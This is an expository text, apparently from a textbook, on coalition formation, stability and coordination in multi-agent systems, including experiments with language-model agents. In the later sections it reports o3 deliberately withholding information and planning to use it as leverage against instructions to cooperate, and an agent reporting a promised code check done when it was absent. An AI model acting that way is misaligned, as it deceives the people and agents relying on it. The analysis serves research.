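For twenty agents, this means examining 524,288 partitions, about one in every hundred million, to guarantee at least 5% of the best total. No smaller search guarantees anything, because a coalition it missed could be worth any amount. Examining one more partition, with every agent alone, doubles the guarantee to 10% because it rules out the worst case, in which all the value comes from agents working alone.

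After that, the guarantee improves slowly. Rahwan and colleagues calculate that for 24 agents, searching the first 8.4 million partitions guarantees finding one worth at least 8.33% of the best total, but raising the guarantee to 25% requires searching more than 22 trillion others. The guarantee cannot exceed 50% until the search has covered every partition.

These guarantees are weak because they have to hold whatever the coalitions are worth. Rahwan and colleagues get stronger guarantees by using the coalitions' actual worths. They group partitions by the sizes of their coalitions, and give each group a ceiling by adding up the highest worths for those sizes. In the four-agent example, partitions into two pairs have a ceiling of 20, because the best pair is worth 10. Partitions into one pair and two single agents have a ceiling of 10, and all the others have a ceiling of 0. Once the search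 finds the total of 16, it can discard everything except the partitions into two pairs. In tests with randomly generated worths, the first solution usually came with a guarantee of at least 40%. For 27 agents, the algorithm found the best partition in 0.175% of the time that the fastest earlier method took.

All these methods also need a worth for every coalition. A compact representation specifies these worths without listing each one. Airiau describes one that uses rules, each consisting of a set of agents and a number. A coalition's worth is the sum of the numbers for all the sets it contains. The three firms' original game needs only four rules, which match the four simple games that gave its Shapley value. In coalitional skill games, another compact form, the designer lists each agent's skills and the skills each task requires. A coalition's worth then depends on which tasks its members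 can complete.

Finding the best way to divide agents into coalitions is also easier when many coalitions are impossible. Vinyals, Voice and colleagues (2013), in *A Hierarchical Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation*, consider only coalitions allowed by a graph of relationships between the agents. For certain graphs, this cut memory use by a factor of a million and solution times from hours to minutes.

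When self-interested agents divide the search for the best partition among themselves, an agent may report the partition that gives it the highest payoff and hide one that is better for the whole system. Sandholm and colleagues suggest that a randomly chosen agent repeat another's share of the search, and collect a fine if it finds a better partition than the other reported. A large enough fine makes honest searching very likely but never certain, because no agent would bother to check others that were sure to be honest.

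### Partitions that nobody wants to leave

The firms in the earlier examples could divide a coalition's worth however they liked, but agents often cannot. A rule may make them share equally, or they may care about something that payments cannot transfer, such as whom they work with. In a hedonic game, which models such cases, each agent ranks the coalitions it could belong to and cares only about who is in its own.

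Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, use three standard definitions of stability for these games:

- A partition is Nash-stable if no agent would rather move, by itself, to another existing coalition or to being alone.
- It is individually stable if no agent can make a move that it prefers without making some member of the coalition it joins worse off.
- It is core-stable if no group of agents could form a new coalition that every one of them strictly prefers.

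Every Nash-stable partition is individually stable, but a partition can be Nash-stable without being core-stable, and the reverse.

Guo and colleagues describe a highly capable agent H and a less capable agent L. Alone, H gets 0.85 and L gets 0.25, while together they get about 0.32 each. No partition is Nash-stable, because L wants to join H when they are apart and H wants to leave when they are together. Staying apart is still stable in the other two senses, because L's move would make H worse off. Nash stability is therefore too demanding wherever a coalition can refuse new members.

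With three agents, there may be no stable partition in any of these senses. Suppose they have the following preferences:

| Agent | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | with B | with C | alone | all three |
| B | with C | with A | alone | all three |
| C | with A | with B | alone | all three |

Agents A, B and C would each rather be alone than all together, and any two would rather pair up than stay alone. If A and B are paired, B leaves A for C, because B prefers C and C would rather be with B than alone. Then C leaves B for A, who is now alone and accepts, and A leaves C for B, which restores the original pair. Every move benefits both the agent who moves and the agent it joins, so requiring the new partner's consent doesn't stop the cycle.

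### A stable partition that wastes value

Stable partitions can also be bad for the system. Suppose the four agents from the table of worths can form only pairs, and each pair must split its worth equally. The best partition puts A with C and B with D, for a total worth of 16, and gives everyone 4. But A and B are worth 10 together, so they can leave their partners and get 5 each. C and D then get nothing, and the total falls to 10. This new partition is stable because neither A nor B can do better.

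The better partition is Nash stable, meaning that no agent can gain by moving alone. A cannot gain this way because B already has a partner and a group of three is worth nothing. A gains only if B leaves D at the same time. Checking each agent separately misses this joint departure, which breaks up the partition, and only core stability takes it into account.

When agents form pairs and split the value equally, a core-stable partition is worth at least half as much as the best partition. For every pair in the best partition, at least one member must be in a stable pair worth at least as much, or the two would leave together. Each stable pair has only two members, so it can meet this condition for at most two pairs of the best partition. The stable total can come very close to half: if AC and BD were worth 9.9 each, A and B would still leave for their 10, and the total would fall from 19.8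 to 10.

Payments between partners can restore the better partition. If C gives A 1 out of its equal share of 4, and D does the same for B, then A and B have 5 each and C and D have 3 each. A and B no longer gain by leaving, since they already have 10 between them. C and D prefer 3 to the nothing they would get if their partners left. No money needs to pass between the pairs. However, C and D must keep paying once the pairs have formed, which raises the question of enforcement.

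In general, when agents can make payments within their coalitions, any stable partition has the highest possible total worth. A partition is stable here if every possible coalition already receives at least its own worth, which is the core condition applied to a partition. The coalitions in any other partition therefore already receive at least what they are worth, so the agents' current total is at least the total worth of that other partition. This result is not guaranteed when coalitions must split their worth equally.

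The best partition isn't always stable, even with payments. When the three firms face a coordination cost of 20 per pair, the best partition pairs A with B, who share 70, and leaves C with nothing. But C could save 60 with A or 50 with B. To keep C from luring either away, A would need at least 60 and B at least 50. That totals 110, more than the 70 they have, so the firms have no stable partition.

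### Language-model agents choosing their partners

Guo and colleagues model language-model agents as players in a hedonic game. Each agent has scores between 0 and 1 for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. A coalition takes its best member's score for each skill, averages the three and subtracts a coordination cost. For k members, the cost is

0.15 × k^1.3

which comes to 0.15 for a single agent, about 0.37 for two and about 0.63 for three. The members then share the result equally.

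Their first theorem gives conditions under which a Nash-stable partition exists. If an agent values two coalitions differently, the values must differ by at least some gap δ, and the agent must be able to tell the coalitions apart with an error margin below δ/2. Replacing a member with a more capable one must never lower a coalition's worth. Any move that benefits the agent making it must also raise the total worth of all the coalitions. Since the total rises with every such move and there are finitely many partitions, the moves must eventually stop at a Nash-stable partition.

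The theorem depends mostly on the last condition, which assumes that what is good for a single agent is also good for the system. It therefore guarantees stability only where much of the conflict between designer and agents is already absent. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the models they tested do not meet the condition on errors. They estimate a gap of about 0.08, which allows a margin of up to 0.04, but the models' margins were between 0.14 and 0.22.

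A second theorem allows for errors by giving a minimum probability of stability, based on how often a model repeats the same choice when asked again and assuming that these choices are independent. For the tested agents, Guo and colleagues calculate a minimum of about 35%. One factor in this calculation, 0.90, was measured in the experiment, where 90% of the episodes with consistent choices ended in stability. With the theorem's own lower limit for that factor, the minimum would be about 15%.

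The experiment used six agents, two each based on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all 2024 models. In each episode, the agents received a question and a starting partition. Each agent then reported whether it preferred a different coalition, and one agent could move per round. An episode ended when no agent preferred to move, or after 30 rounds. To check stability, the researchers asked for each preference three times and took the majority answer. They ran 400 episodes for each method of choosing coalitions.

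| How the agents chose | Nash-stable | Consistency of choices | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 41.8% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 0.86 | 0.81 |

The researchers' own prompt, Coalition-of-Thought, instructs each agent to compare the members' skills, look for gaps, estimate performance and coordination costs, and then choose based on the share it expects to receive. With this prompt, stability fell as the number of agents grew, from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten.

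Choosing teams for stability alone would have meant choosing less accurate ones. The most stable teams, made up only of Claude agents, reached stability in 81.2% of episodes, with an accuracy of 0.74. Mixed teams were less stable but had an accuracy of 0.81. Raising the assumed coordination cost also made partitions more stable and answers less accurate.

Guo and colleagues call a partition stable if the models say they do not want to move, even if the payoff formula implies they would gain by moving. The 73.2% stability rate therefore shows how often the models stopped asking to move, not how often they had nothing to gain by moving. By the published formula and skill scores, every agent would get more alone than in a coalition. The strongest gets about 0.57 alone but only 0.18 with the other GPT-4 agent. Even a pair with perfect scores in every skill would give each member less than 0.32,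 and the weakest agent gets 0.51 alone. Yet with the Coalition-of-Thought prompt, the coalitions had 2.1 members on average.

The same scores violate the condition on gaps. The strongest agent gets 0.182 with the other GPT-4 agent and 0.185 with one of the Claude agents, a difference of only 0.003, far below 0.08. Guo and colleagues also assume that the models report their preferences truthfully, and leave designing a system that rewards truthful reporting to future work. They expect newer models to be more consistent and therefore more stable, but have not tested any.

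Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Internet of Agentic AI*, propose an algorithm that an agent in a large network could use to assemble a team for one task. The algorithm starts from the node where the task arises and looks at that node's immediate neighbours. It lists the teams that have all the required skills, keeps those whose reward covers their computing and communication costs, and picks the one that needs the least effort. If no team qualifies, the search extends one step further into the network.

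The test was a numerical simulation of 40 nodes, with no language models. The task was a medical case that required five skills, from reading intake forms to checking insurance. The algorithm found a team of three nodes within two steps of the start, with a cost of 4.51 and a reward of 8.25. But because the search stops at the first distance where any team qualifies, it can miss a better team further away. Choosing the least effort also doesn't necessarily give the largest surplus of reward over cost.

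Yang and Zhu call their teams incentive-compatible, meaning that no member would do better elsewhere. But in their analysis only one task exists at a time and an agent outside the team earns nothing, so the condition requires only that no member lose by taking part. The four agents who split equally would meet this condition in their best partition, because each gets 4 rather than nothing. A and B would still leave, because each can get 5 by teaming up with the other. Yang and Zhu leave to future work the case of several simultaneous tasks, where agents have such alternatives.

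## Why do agents with a common goal fail to act together?

The agents in the last section broke up good partitions because some of them could earn more elsewhere. In a common-payoff game nobody has that temptation, but the agents can still end up with a poor outcome.

### Equally good options

Two friends lose each other in a town with n identical cafés, and their phones are dead. Any café will do, as long as both go there. If each picks one at random, they both end up in a particular café with probability 1/n², and there are n cafés, so they meet with probability 1/n. With ten cafés, two friends meet 10% of the time, and three friends all meet 1% of the time. Meeting at any of the cafés is both a Nash equilibrium and efficient, so neither criterion helps them choose one.

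Thinking harder doesn't help either, because the cafés are alike. The friends need a difference that they both notice. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had agreed on neither. Most chose Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. Schelling called such options focal points. Noon is no better a time to meet than eleven o'clock, but people expect each other to think of it.

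A failed attempt can also set some cafés apart from the rest. If the friends learn after a miss where the other one went, two of the ten cafés now stand out. If each friend then picks one of those two at random, every later try has a 50% chance of success, and they need 2.8 tries on average instead of 10. With three cafés, only one remains untried after a miss, so both can go there next.

### A better option that best replies don't single out

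In the Hi-Lo game, two agents each choose High or Low. They get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ. Most people see at once that both should choose High, but this is surprisingly difficult to derive from the usual assumptions of game theory.

An agent looking for its best reply should choose High if it thinks the other will do so with probability p greater than 1/3, because 2p is then greater than 1 − p. Its choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to choose, and the other's choice depends on what it expects the first to choose. If each expects the other to choose Low, Low is the best reply for both, so both choosing Low is a Nash equilibrium. Hunting hare in the stag hunt guarantees a payoff of 3, whereas choosing Low yields 0 if the other agent chooses High.

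John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten dealt with such cases by adding the principle that rational players prefer an equilibrium that is better for all of them. This gives the right answer but assumes what we wanted to explain.

Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden proposed that agents can reason as members of a team. Each agent asks "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do, given what the other will do?" It lists the possible combinations of actions, finds the one that is best for the group, and does its own part. In Hi-Lo the best combination is for both to choose High, so each chooses High without needing to predict the other's choice. Bacharach thought that people reason this way when they come to see themselves as a group. In Sugden's version, a member does its part only if it has reason to expect that the others will do theirs.

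Team reasoning, as Bacharach and Sugden describe it, changes how agents reason without changing what they want. Concern for the other agent's welfare would change what they want but leave both equilibria in Hi-Lo. If each agent cared about the sum of the two payoffs, the values would only double, from 2 and 1 to 4 and 2.

A critic can reply that the problem of expectations arises again, because an agent has no reason to reason as a team member unless it expects the other to do the same. If the other reasons as a team member with probability q and otherwise chooses Low, High yields 2q on average and Low yields 1 − q, so High is better only if q is above 1/3, the same threshold as before. The critic can add that individual reasoning also leads to High, given a modest assumption. An agent that has no idea what the other will do, and so gives each choice a probability of 1/2, expects 1 from High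 and 1/2 from Low.

The second reply explains why people choose High better than it justifies it, because it assumes the partner chooses at random rather than being equally rational. The first reply seems correct to me, but it matters mainly when agents have different designers, because a single designer can program every agent to find the best joint plan and do its part. Even then, team reasoning cannot help the friends in the town, because ten joint plans are equally good.

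### Information in different places

Agents in these games know all the options and payoffs. In most real tasks, each agent knows something the others don't. The standard model of this problem is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It consists of:

- a set of agents, and a set S of states that the world can be in;
- for each agent, a set of actions and a set of observations it might make;
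- the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the agents take the joint action a;
- the probability of each combination of observations after a joint action;
- a single reward R(s, a), which all the agents share;
- a horizon T, the number of steps.

An agent's policy specifies an action for every possible sequence of its own observations. The problem is to find the combination of policies with the highest expected total reward. Suppose two robots are searching a burning building and each can see only its own corridor. Each robot's best move depends on what the other has seen, but it has to guess that from its own observations.

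The number of possible policies grows fast with the number of steps. With two actions and two observations at each step, an agent that acts three times needs instructions for 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 situations, which allows 2⁷ = 128 policies. Two such agents have 16,384 combinations of policies. If they act five times, each has about 2.1 billion policies, and together they have about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ combinations.

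Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in the early 2000s that the finite-horizon problem is NEXP-complete, even for two agents. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to write down and check, and a complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. Mathematicians have proved that no method solves every large case of an NEXP-complete problem quickly, but they only suspect this of NP-hard problems. Particular cases may be much easier, but the worst case is this hard even if a single planner computes all the policies in advance and the agents follow them perfectly.

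If the robots could share every observation instantly and without using any resources, they would face the same problem as one agent with two bodies, which is still hard but belongs to a class that researchers think is easier. Jennings explains in *Commitments and conventions* that real systems can rarely do this, because keeping every agent informed of everything takes too much bandwidth and the effort of working out the best allocation of activities can outweigh the benefit. With a central controller, only one agent needs the full picture, but that agent can become a bottleneck, and the whole system stops if it fails.

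### Conventions, roles and commitments

The simplest remedy in distributed AI is a convention, a rule that each agent follows because it expects the others to follow it. If the cafés have names, the friends will meet every time if they follow a rule of going to the first in alphabetical order. More generally, agents that can list the equilibria in the same order can always choose the first, but they have to agree on this rule beforehand and describe the options in the same way. A convention can also suit the task poorly, like the traffic law that prevented collisions by sending robots on long tours.

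Sometimes agents need to do different things. Two robots that reach a doorway together will collide if both follow the rule "go first", and wait forever if both follow "let the other go first". Roles solve this by dividing a joint plan into parts and assigning each part to an agent. For example, the robot with the lower serial number might always go first.

A plan made in advance may stop making sense halfway through. Jennings therefore distinguishes commitments, which are pledges to follow a course of action, from rules for reconsidering them when circumstances change, which he also calls conventions, in a narrower sense than usual. A commitment makes an agent predictable, so others can plan around it, and the agent doesn't have to reconsider its options constantly. But an agent that never gave up a commitment would keep searching for a lost object after someone else had found it.

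Jennings restates an influential theory of intention by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque as a rule of this kind. An agent should consider dropping its commitment to a goal on any of three grounds:

- It believes the goal has been achieved.
- It no longer believes the goal will be achieved.
- It no longer has the motive for which it adopted the goal.

Jennings separates an agent's commitment to a goal from the rule for when to drop it, so a designer can change either one without changing the other. Cohen and Levesque's original theory requires an agent to drop a goal it believes is impossible, so it cannot describe an agent that keeps pursuing such a goal.

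An agent acting alone may drop a goal once it believes the goal is achieved, impossible or pointless, but this rule is not enough for a team. Suppose two robots are carrying a table, and one learns that the room they are taking it to is locked. Under the individual rule, it may simply let go. In Levesque, Cohen and Nunes's theory of joint intentions, an agent that privately discovers one of these things about a shared goal must also try to make it known to the whole team. The first robot must therefore try to warn the second before letting go.

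Jennings proposes that every method of coordination can be reduced to commitments and rules for reviewing them. This is hard to test, because one can describe almost any regular behaviour as a commitment. More usefully, he observes that an outsider often cannot tell from behaviour alone why agents succeeded or failed. In an example he borrows from the philosopher John Searle, people in a park run to the same tree because it has started to rain, but dancers might make the same movements because their choreography requires it.

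In another of Jennings's examples, a robot sees a second robot heading for exit 2 and therefore chooses exit 1. The second robot was only going to pick something up near exit 2 and also leaves by exit 1, so the two get in each other's way. Jennings says that they coordinated but behaved incoherently, because he defines coordination as a process of reasoning about others. If coordination instead means that actions fit together, the robots tried to coordinate and failed. The cause was the first robot's false belief about the second robot's plan, which an observer could not have identified from the crash alone. Such beliefs are easier to detect in experiments with language models, because the agents leave a written record of their messages and sometimes of their reasoning.

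### Half a puzzle each

*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang et al., 2026) measured how much worse language models do when two of them have to combine their information. It tested 11 models from seven providers on 32 kinds of puzzle, such as mazes, family trees and meeting schedules. In the solo condition, one copy of a model received the whole puzzle and could revise its answer once. In the paired condition, two copies each received part of the puzzle, which was not enough to solve it alone, and could exchange messages up to 50 times. Each model attempted each puzzle type 50 times in each condition, for a score between 0 and 1.

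On average, the pairs scored about 28% lower than the same models did alone. The weakest models lost about half their solo score and the strongest much less. Every model lost most on spatial puzzles such as mazes, less on questions about relationships, and least on scheduling and similar puzzles, where pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and pairs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better than one copy alone.

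In a further test, a single agent received both partial views, exactly as the two partners would have seen them, and had to combine them. It kept 93–99% of the full-puzzle score. The models could therefore merge the two halves quite well, and 80–86% of the loss arose only when two agents had to do it by talking. A pair could presumably have avoided much of this loss if one agent had copied its entire view into its first message and let the other solve the puzzle.

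In the transcript of one maze, two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed on a first move and ended the conversation after four messages. In a street-map puzzle, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 swapped rows and columns when it listed the walls it could see, and its partner never questioned the list. In another maze, an agent wrote out a combined map with a wall on a certain square, then declared that square open when it checked its route.

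Sun and colleagues group the failures into four stages. Agents state facts that neither of them has seen, fail to ask for what they need, don't combine their two views before proposing an answer, or accept an answer without working through it again. Two-thirds of failed conversations had problems at two or more stages. With instructions to prevent all four, the pairs recovered about 38% (±14 percentage points) of the lost score. Conversations also shortened from an average of 18.2 turns to 15.9, although individual messages grew longer.

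Sun and colleagues' description of the puzzles as solvable by a single agent is only roughly true of the weaker models, since GPT-4o-mini averaged less than 0.6 even with the whole puzzle. They also present the loss as a failure of superadditivity, because a pair does worse than its better member alone. But that member had the whole puzzle when alone and only part of it in the pair, whereas in the cooperative games of the earlier sections, an agent has the same resources whether or not it joins a coalition. The experiment therefore measures the loss from splitting information between two agents, not from joining forces.

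### Two programmers and one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on something closer to ordinary work, using 652 programming tasks built from 12 open-source software libraries. Each task is to add two compatible features to the same program, usually in overlapping code. Two agents, each assigned one feature, work on separate copies of the program and can message each other at any time. Software then merges their changes, and the pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent is assigned both features.

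| Model | Tasks solved by one agent | Tasks solved by two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 | 183 | −42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 | 168 | −45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 | 91 | −61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 | 87 | −38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 | 30 | −27% |

A model's coding ability did not reliably predict how well it worked with a partner. MiniMax-M2 solved more tasks alone than either Qwen model, but its success rate fell by a larger proportion in pairs. In a smaller test of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

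Being able to send messages made almost no difference to success. With GPT-5, about 27.9% of tasks succeeded whether or not the agents could communicate, even though messages took up as much as a fifth of the agents' steps. Messages did help most models avoid editing the same lines. Edits conflicted in 29.4% of cases when an agent began with a plan and in 51.5% when it did not. But two agents can agree on who edits which lines and still write code that doesn't work together.

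One pair of agents had to extend a function that sorts items into groups. One agent was adding an option to treat capital and small letters as different, and the other was adding an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages totalling over 3,000 words, much of it about line numbers. The first agent said its option should be off by default. The second later said it was on by default, and neither noticed the contradiction.

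To find out why pairs failed, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts and assigned each a main cause:

| Cause | Share | What happened in one example |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | An agent was told of its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent promised to add a check at certain lines and reported it done, but the merged program did not contain it. |
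| Communication | 26% | An agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and got no answer. |

These categories closely match the problems that distributed AI set out to solve. The failure of expectation resembles the robot's mistake about the exits, except that here the agent had received the correct information and didn't use it. In the commitment example, the partner relied on a pledge it couldn't check, because it couldn't see the other copy of the program. Successful pairs tended to make promises that were easier to rely on, such as exact line ranges for each agent or a division of work both explicitly confirmed. Khatua and colleagues suggest building such checks into the agents' tools, for example by having an agent paste the code it has written into its message.

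The separate copies probably account for part of the loss, since human programmers can usually look at a colleague's work before merging it. Khatua and colleagues contrast their results with human teams, where extra members usually help, but they did not test people on the same tasks. They also tested only models from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

In both experiments, when an agent doesn't answer a question, the score is the same whether the agent was distracted, confused or unwilling to help. Khatua and colleagues' category of commitment is ambiguous in the same way, because an agent can break a promise by mistake or by choice.

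### Unwilling or unable?

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tried to separate these explanations. Ten copies of one model play a 20-round game. They start with 100 pieces of information spread among them, and each agent always has two tasks that require four pieces each. A public directory shows who holds what. An agent can ask for pieces, send pieces to others and submit finished tasks any number of times. There is no penalty for sending a piece, and the sender keeps its own copy. Each finished task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it, but all the agents are instructed to cooperate and maximise the total.

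The best strategy is simply to ask everyone who has what you need, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A program that follows these rules finishes about 204 tasks. Yadav and colleagues ran eight models five times each and compared the results with this figure.

They then automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, the system sends all the necessary requests, and the agents only have to decide whether to answer them. If they still do badly, they are probably not sharing. In the other condition, the system answers every request truthfully, and the agents only have to ask and submit. If they still do badly, they probably lack skill, since nobody can withhold anything.

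The first three columns of figures show each result as a percentage of the best possible one. The last two show how much the normal result changed when the researchers explained the best strategy or paid agents for sharing.

| Model | Normal | Requests automated | Answers automated | Strategy spelled out | Bonus for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 | +2% | +1% |
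| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 | +6% | −5% |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 | +25% | +20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 | +78% | +47% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 | +99% | +75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 | +21% | +10% |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 | +83% | +191% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 | +64% | +20% |

This design distinguishes an agent that fails to cooperate from one that cooperates but can't do its part, a difference that a total score would hide. Both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash do poorly in the normal game. When the system answers all requests, o3 rises to 94.9% of the best result, so it can ask and submit. When the system makes the requests, o3 stays at about 15%, so the problem is that it doesn't share. Gemini 2.5 Flash, in contrast, shares well when asked but is bad at asking and submitting.

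Of the three studies, the one by Yadav and colleagues most directly tests the distinction between cooperation and coordination. It varies the two sides of the exchange separately, in a game where the helper loses nothing by helping. A purely selfish agent would have no immediate reason to refuse, and an agent that followed its instructions would have a reason to help. Sun and colleagues also isolated one component, by giving a single agent both views, but their test separates reasoning from conversation and does not measure willingness.

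Other evidence suggests that o3 was withholding information deliberately. Agents wrote private notes before acting, and 39.3% of o3's notes contained explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage. The figure was zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. A bonus of $1,000 for each piece of information shared nearly tripled o3's output, as one would expect if it had been able to share all along. Even with the bonus, o3 reached only about half of the best possible result.

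Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3's failures were strategic choices, not misunderstandings. But one of the notes they quote suggests that the failures may have been both: "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." Agents in this game keep all the information they send, so o3 didn't need to wait for replies to retain it. o3 may have treated information like a physical good that it could trade only once.

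The results for o3-mini are harder to explain. It reached 50.4% in the normal game but only 17.2% when the system made the requests for it, and GPT-5-mini fell from 38.6% to 18.6%. If automation had only removed an obstacle, performance should not have fallen. Automating the requests must therefore have changed something besides the need to ask, perhaps because the agents received many more requests or because they no longer took part in a two-way exchange. o3-mini also answered 94.6% of requests truthfully in the normal game, which suggests that it was willing to cooperate. Yadav and colleagues class both models as limited by cooperation, but the evidence for o3-mini is weak.

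The remedies don't match the causes of failure as neatly as Yadav and colleagues suggest. They say that a bonus helps unwilling models and explicit instructions help unskilled ones. This pattern holds for o3, but instructions helped GPT-5-mini more than the bonus did, although it supposedly lacked willingness rather than skill. A third remedy, hiding shared information such as the other agents' earnings, more than doubled GPT-4.1-mini's output but reduced Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%.

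They also found almost no correlation between a model's general capability and its performance in the game, but with only eight models, this is weak evidence that no relationship exists. The result doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues, whose stronger models lost less when working in pairs. Greater capability may help agents understand each other without making them more willing to share.

### When agents can work separately

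All three experiments used jobs that require agents to fit their work together. In *When Coordination Is Avoidable*, Ju (2026) argues that many jobs do not. His criterion comes from a theorem in distributed computing: computers can produce correct results without coordinating exactly when their task is monotonic. This means that new information may add to earlier conclusions but never invalidates them. Five analysts who each report on a different region have a monotonic task, because no report can make another one wrong. If four divisions share a $2 million budget, their task is not monotonic, because one division's spending can make another's plan impossible.

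Ju classified 48 of 65 standard business workflows (74%) as monotonic. The other 17 all involved sharing a limited resource, such as money, staff or stock. He then used a language model to classify 13,417 tasks from an American database of occupations, and it labelled 42% of them monotonic.

He also gave ten tasks to teams of language-model agents, with and without a coordinator. Without one, teams failed the four tasks that involved shared resources every time, with all three models. They succeeded at least 90% of the time on the four independent tasks, and 60–100% of the time on the two that only required steps in the right order. Teams with a coordinator used 2.3 to 4.4 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process.

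From these figures Ju estimates how much an organisation would waste if it coordinated everything. If a fraction f of tasks needs coordination, and coordination multiplies the cost of a task by c, the avoidable share of spending is

(1 − f)(c − 1) / c

For the business workflows, f is about 0.26, which gives 42–57%. For the occupational tasks, the range is 24–32%. Ju presents these as upper limits, because real organisations don't coordinate every task equally. The calculation also covers only correctness, and agents who work separately may still produce chapters in clashing styles or duplicate work.

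The 74% includes nine workflows whose steps must happen in a certain order. For the agents building a tower of blocks, getting the order right was the whole coordination problem. Without those nine workflows, the share that needs no coordination at all is 60%.

The classification also depends on how the work is divided. When Ju reconsidered ten of the workflows under other reasonable assumptions, three changed category. If a manager gives each division a fixed share of the budget at the start of the year, the divisions can spend it without consulting one another. Their spending still has to fit together, but the manager has arranged that in advance, much as a traffic law does for robots.

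Ju's argument is therefore a good reason not to assume that all teamwork suffers the losses seen in the three experiments. Khatua and colleagues deliberately chose features whose code overlapped, and Sun and colleagues divided their puzzles so that neither half was enough on its own. A designer who can divide a job into independent parts may avoid most of these losses.

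## How does a binding agreement change what self-interested agents do?

Agents can still be tempted to break a promise even when dividing a job into independent parts removes the need to coordinate. In the prisoner's dilemma, promises fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged. Each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that cooperates therefore lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2.

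Some stronger measures fail too. If A irrevocably commits to cooperating and B knows this, B still gains by defecting, which leaves A with nothing. A third party's recommendation to cooperate doesn't help either, because both agents can ignore it. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CoopEval* that defecting remains the dominant action in all these cases, meaning that it is better than cooperating whatever the other agent does. To change this, an agreement has to reduce the payoff from defecting or make one agent's cooperation depend on the other's.

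### Making defectors pay

Suppose A and B sign an enforceable contract under which a defector pays an amount t to a partner that cooperates. If both defect, neither pays. A's choice now looks like this:

- If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − t by defecting.
- If B defects, A gets t by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

Cooperating is better in the first case if 2 > 3 − t and in the second if t > 1. Both conditions amount to t > 1, so any payment above 1 makes cooperation dominant. With t = 1.5, the payoffs to A and B are:

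| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| A defects | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Both agents now cooperate, so neither has to pay. The two conditions on the payment are the same because defecting gains an agent exactly 1 whether the other agent cooperates or defects. If the two gains differed, the payment would have to exceed the larger one.

The same method works for larger groups. Suppose three agents have 1 each, which they can keep or contribute to a common fund. The fund grows by half and the agents share it equally, so a contributor gets back only 0.5 of its own contribution. Under a contract that lets each contributor collect M from each of the others, an agent that stops contributing gains 0.5 but gives up 2M, and it still owes the other contributors the same amount. Any M above 0.25 therefore makes contributing the dominant strategy.

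The two prisoners have good reason to sign, since each gets 2 with the contract and 1 without it. The contract should take effect only if both accept it. Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed that payments that each agent can promise on its own do not lead to cooperation in this game.

Side payments can also make an agent accept a task that would otherwise leave it worse off. Tewolde and colleagues give an example in which A can earn 1 by working for itself, or nothing by doing a job worth 10 to B. A would reject an agreement that covered only actions, but if B pays A 5 for the job, both end up with 5. Side payments work only if the agents have something like money to transfer.

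### Delegating to a mediator

A mediator is a trusted third party that follows a published plan to act for the agents who delegate to it. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied mediators that cannot punish anyone or control agents who prefer to act for themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a mediator could cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for an agent who delegates alone.

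This table gives one agent's payoff for each of its options:

| Agent's choice | Other delegates | Other cooperates directly | Other defects directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate directly | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect directly | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than acting directly, and it is strictly better if the other agent also delegates. An agent therefore risks nothing by delegating, unlike a hunter who goes after a stag without knowing whether the other hunter will join. But if the other agent is certain to defect directly, delegating gains nothing over defecting, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

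The agents don't need to share a mediator. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes a divorce in which each spouse can hire a lawyer. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else, and lawyers recognise each other's type. If the spouses' payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma, hiring a flexible lawyer has the same payoffs as delegating to the mediator, so it is never worse than the alternatives.

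### Programs that read each other's code

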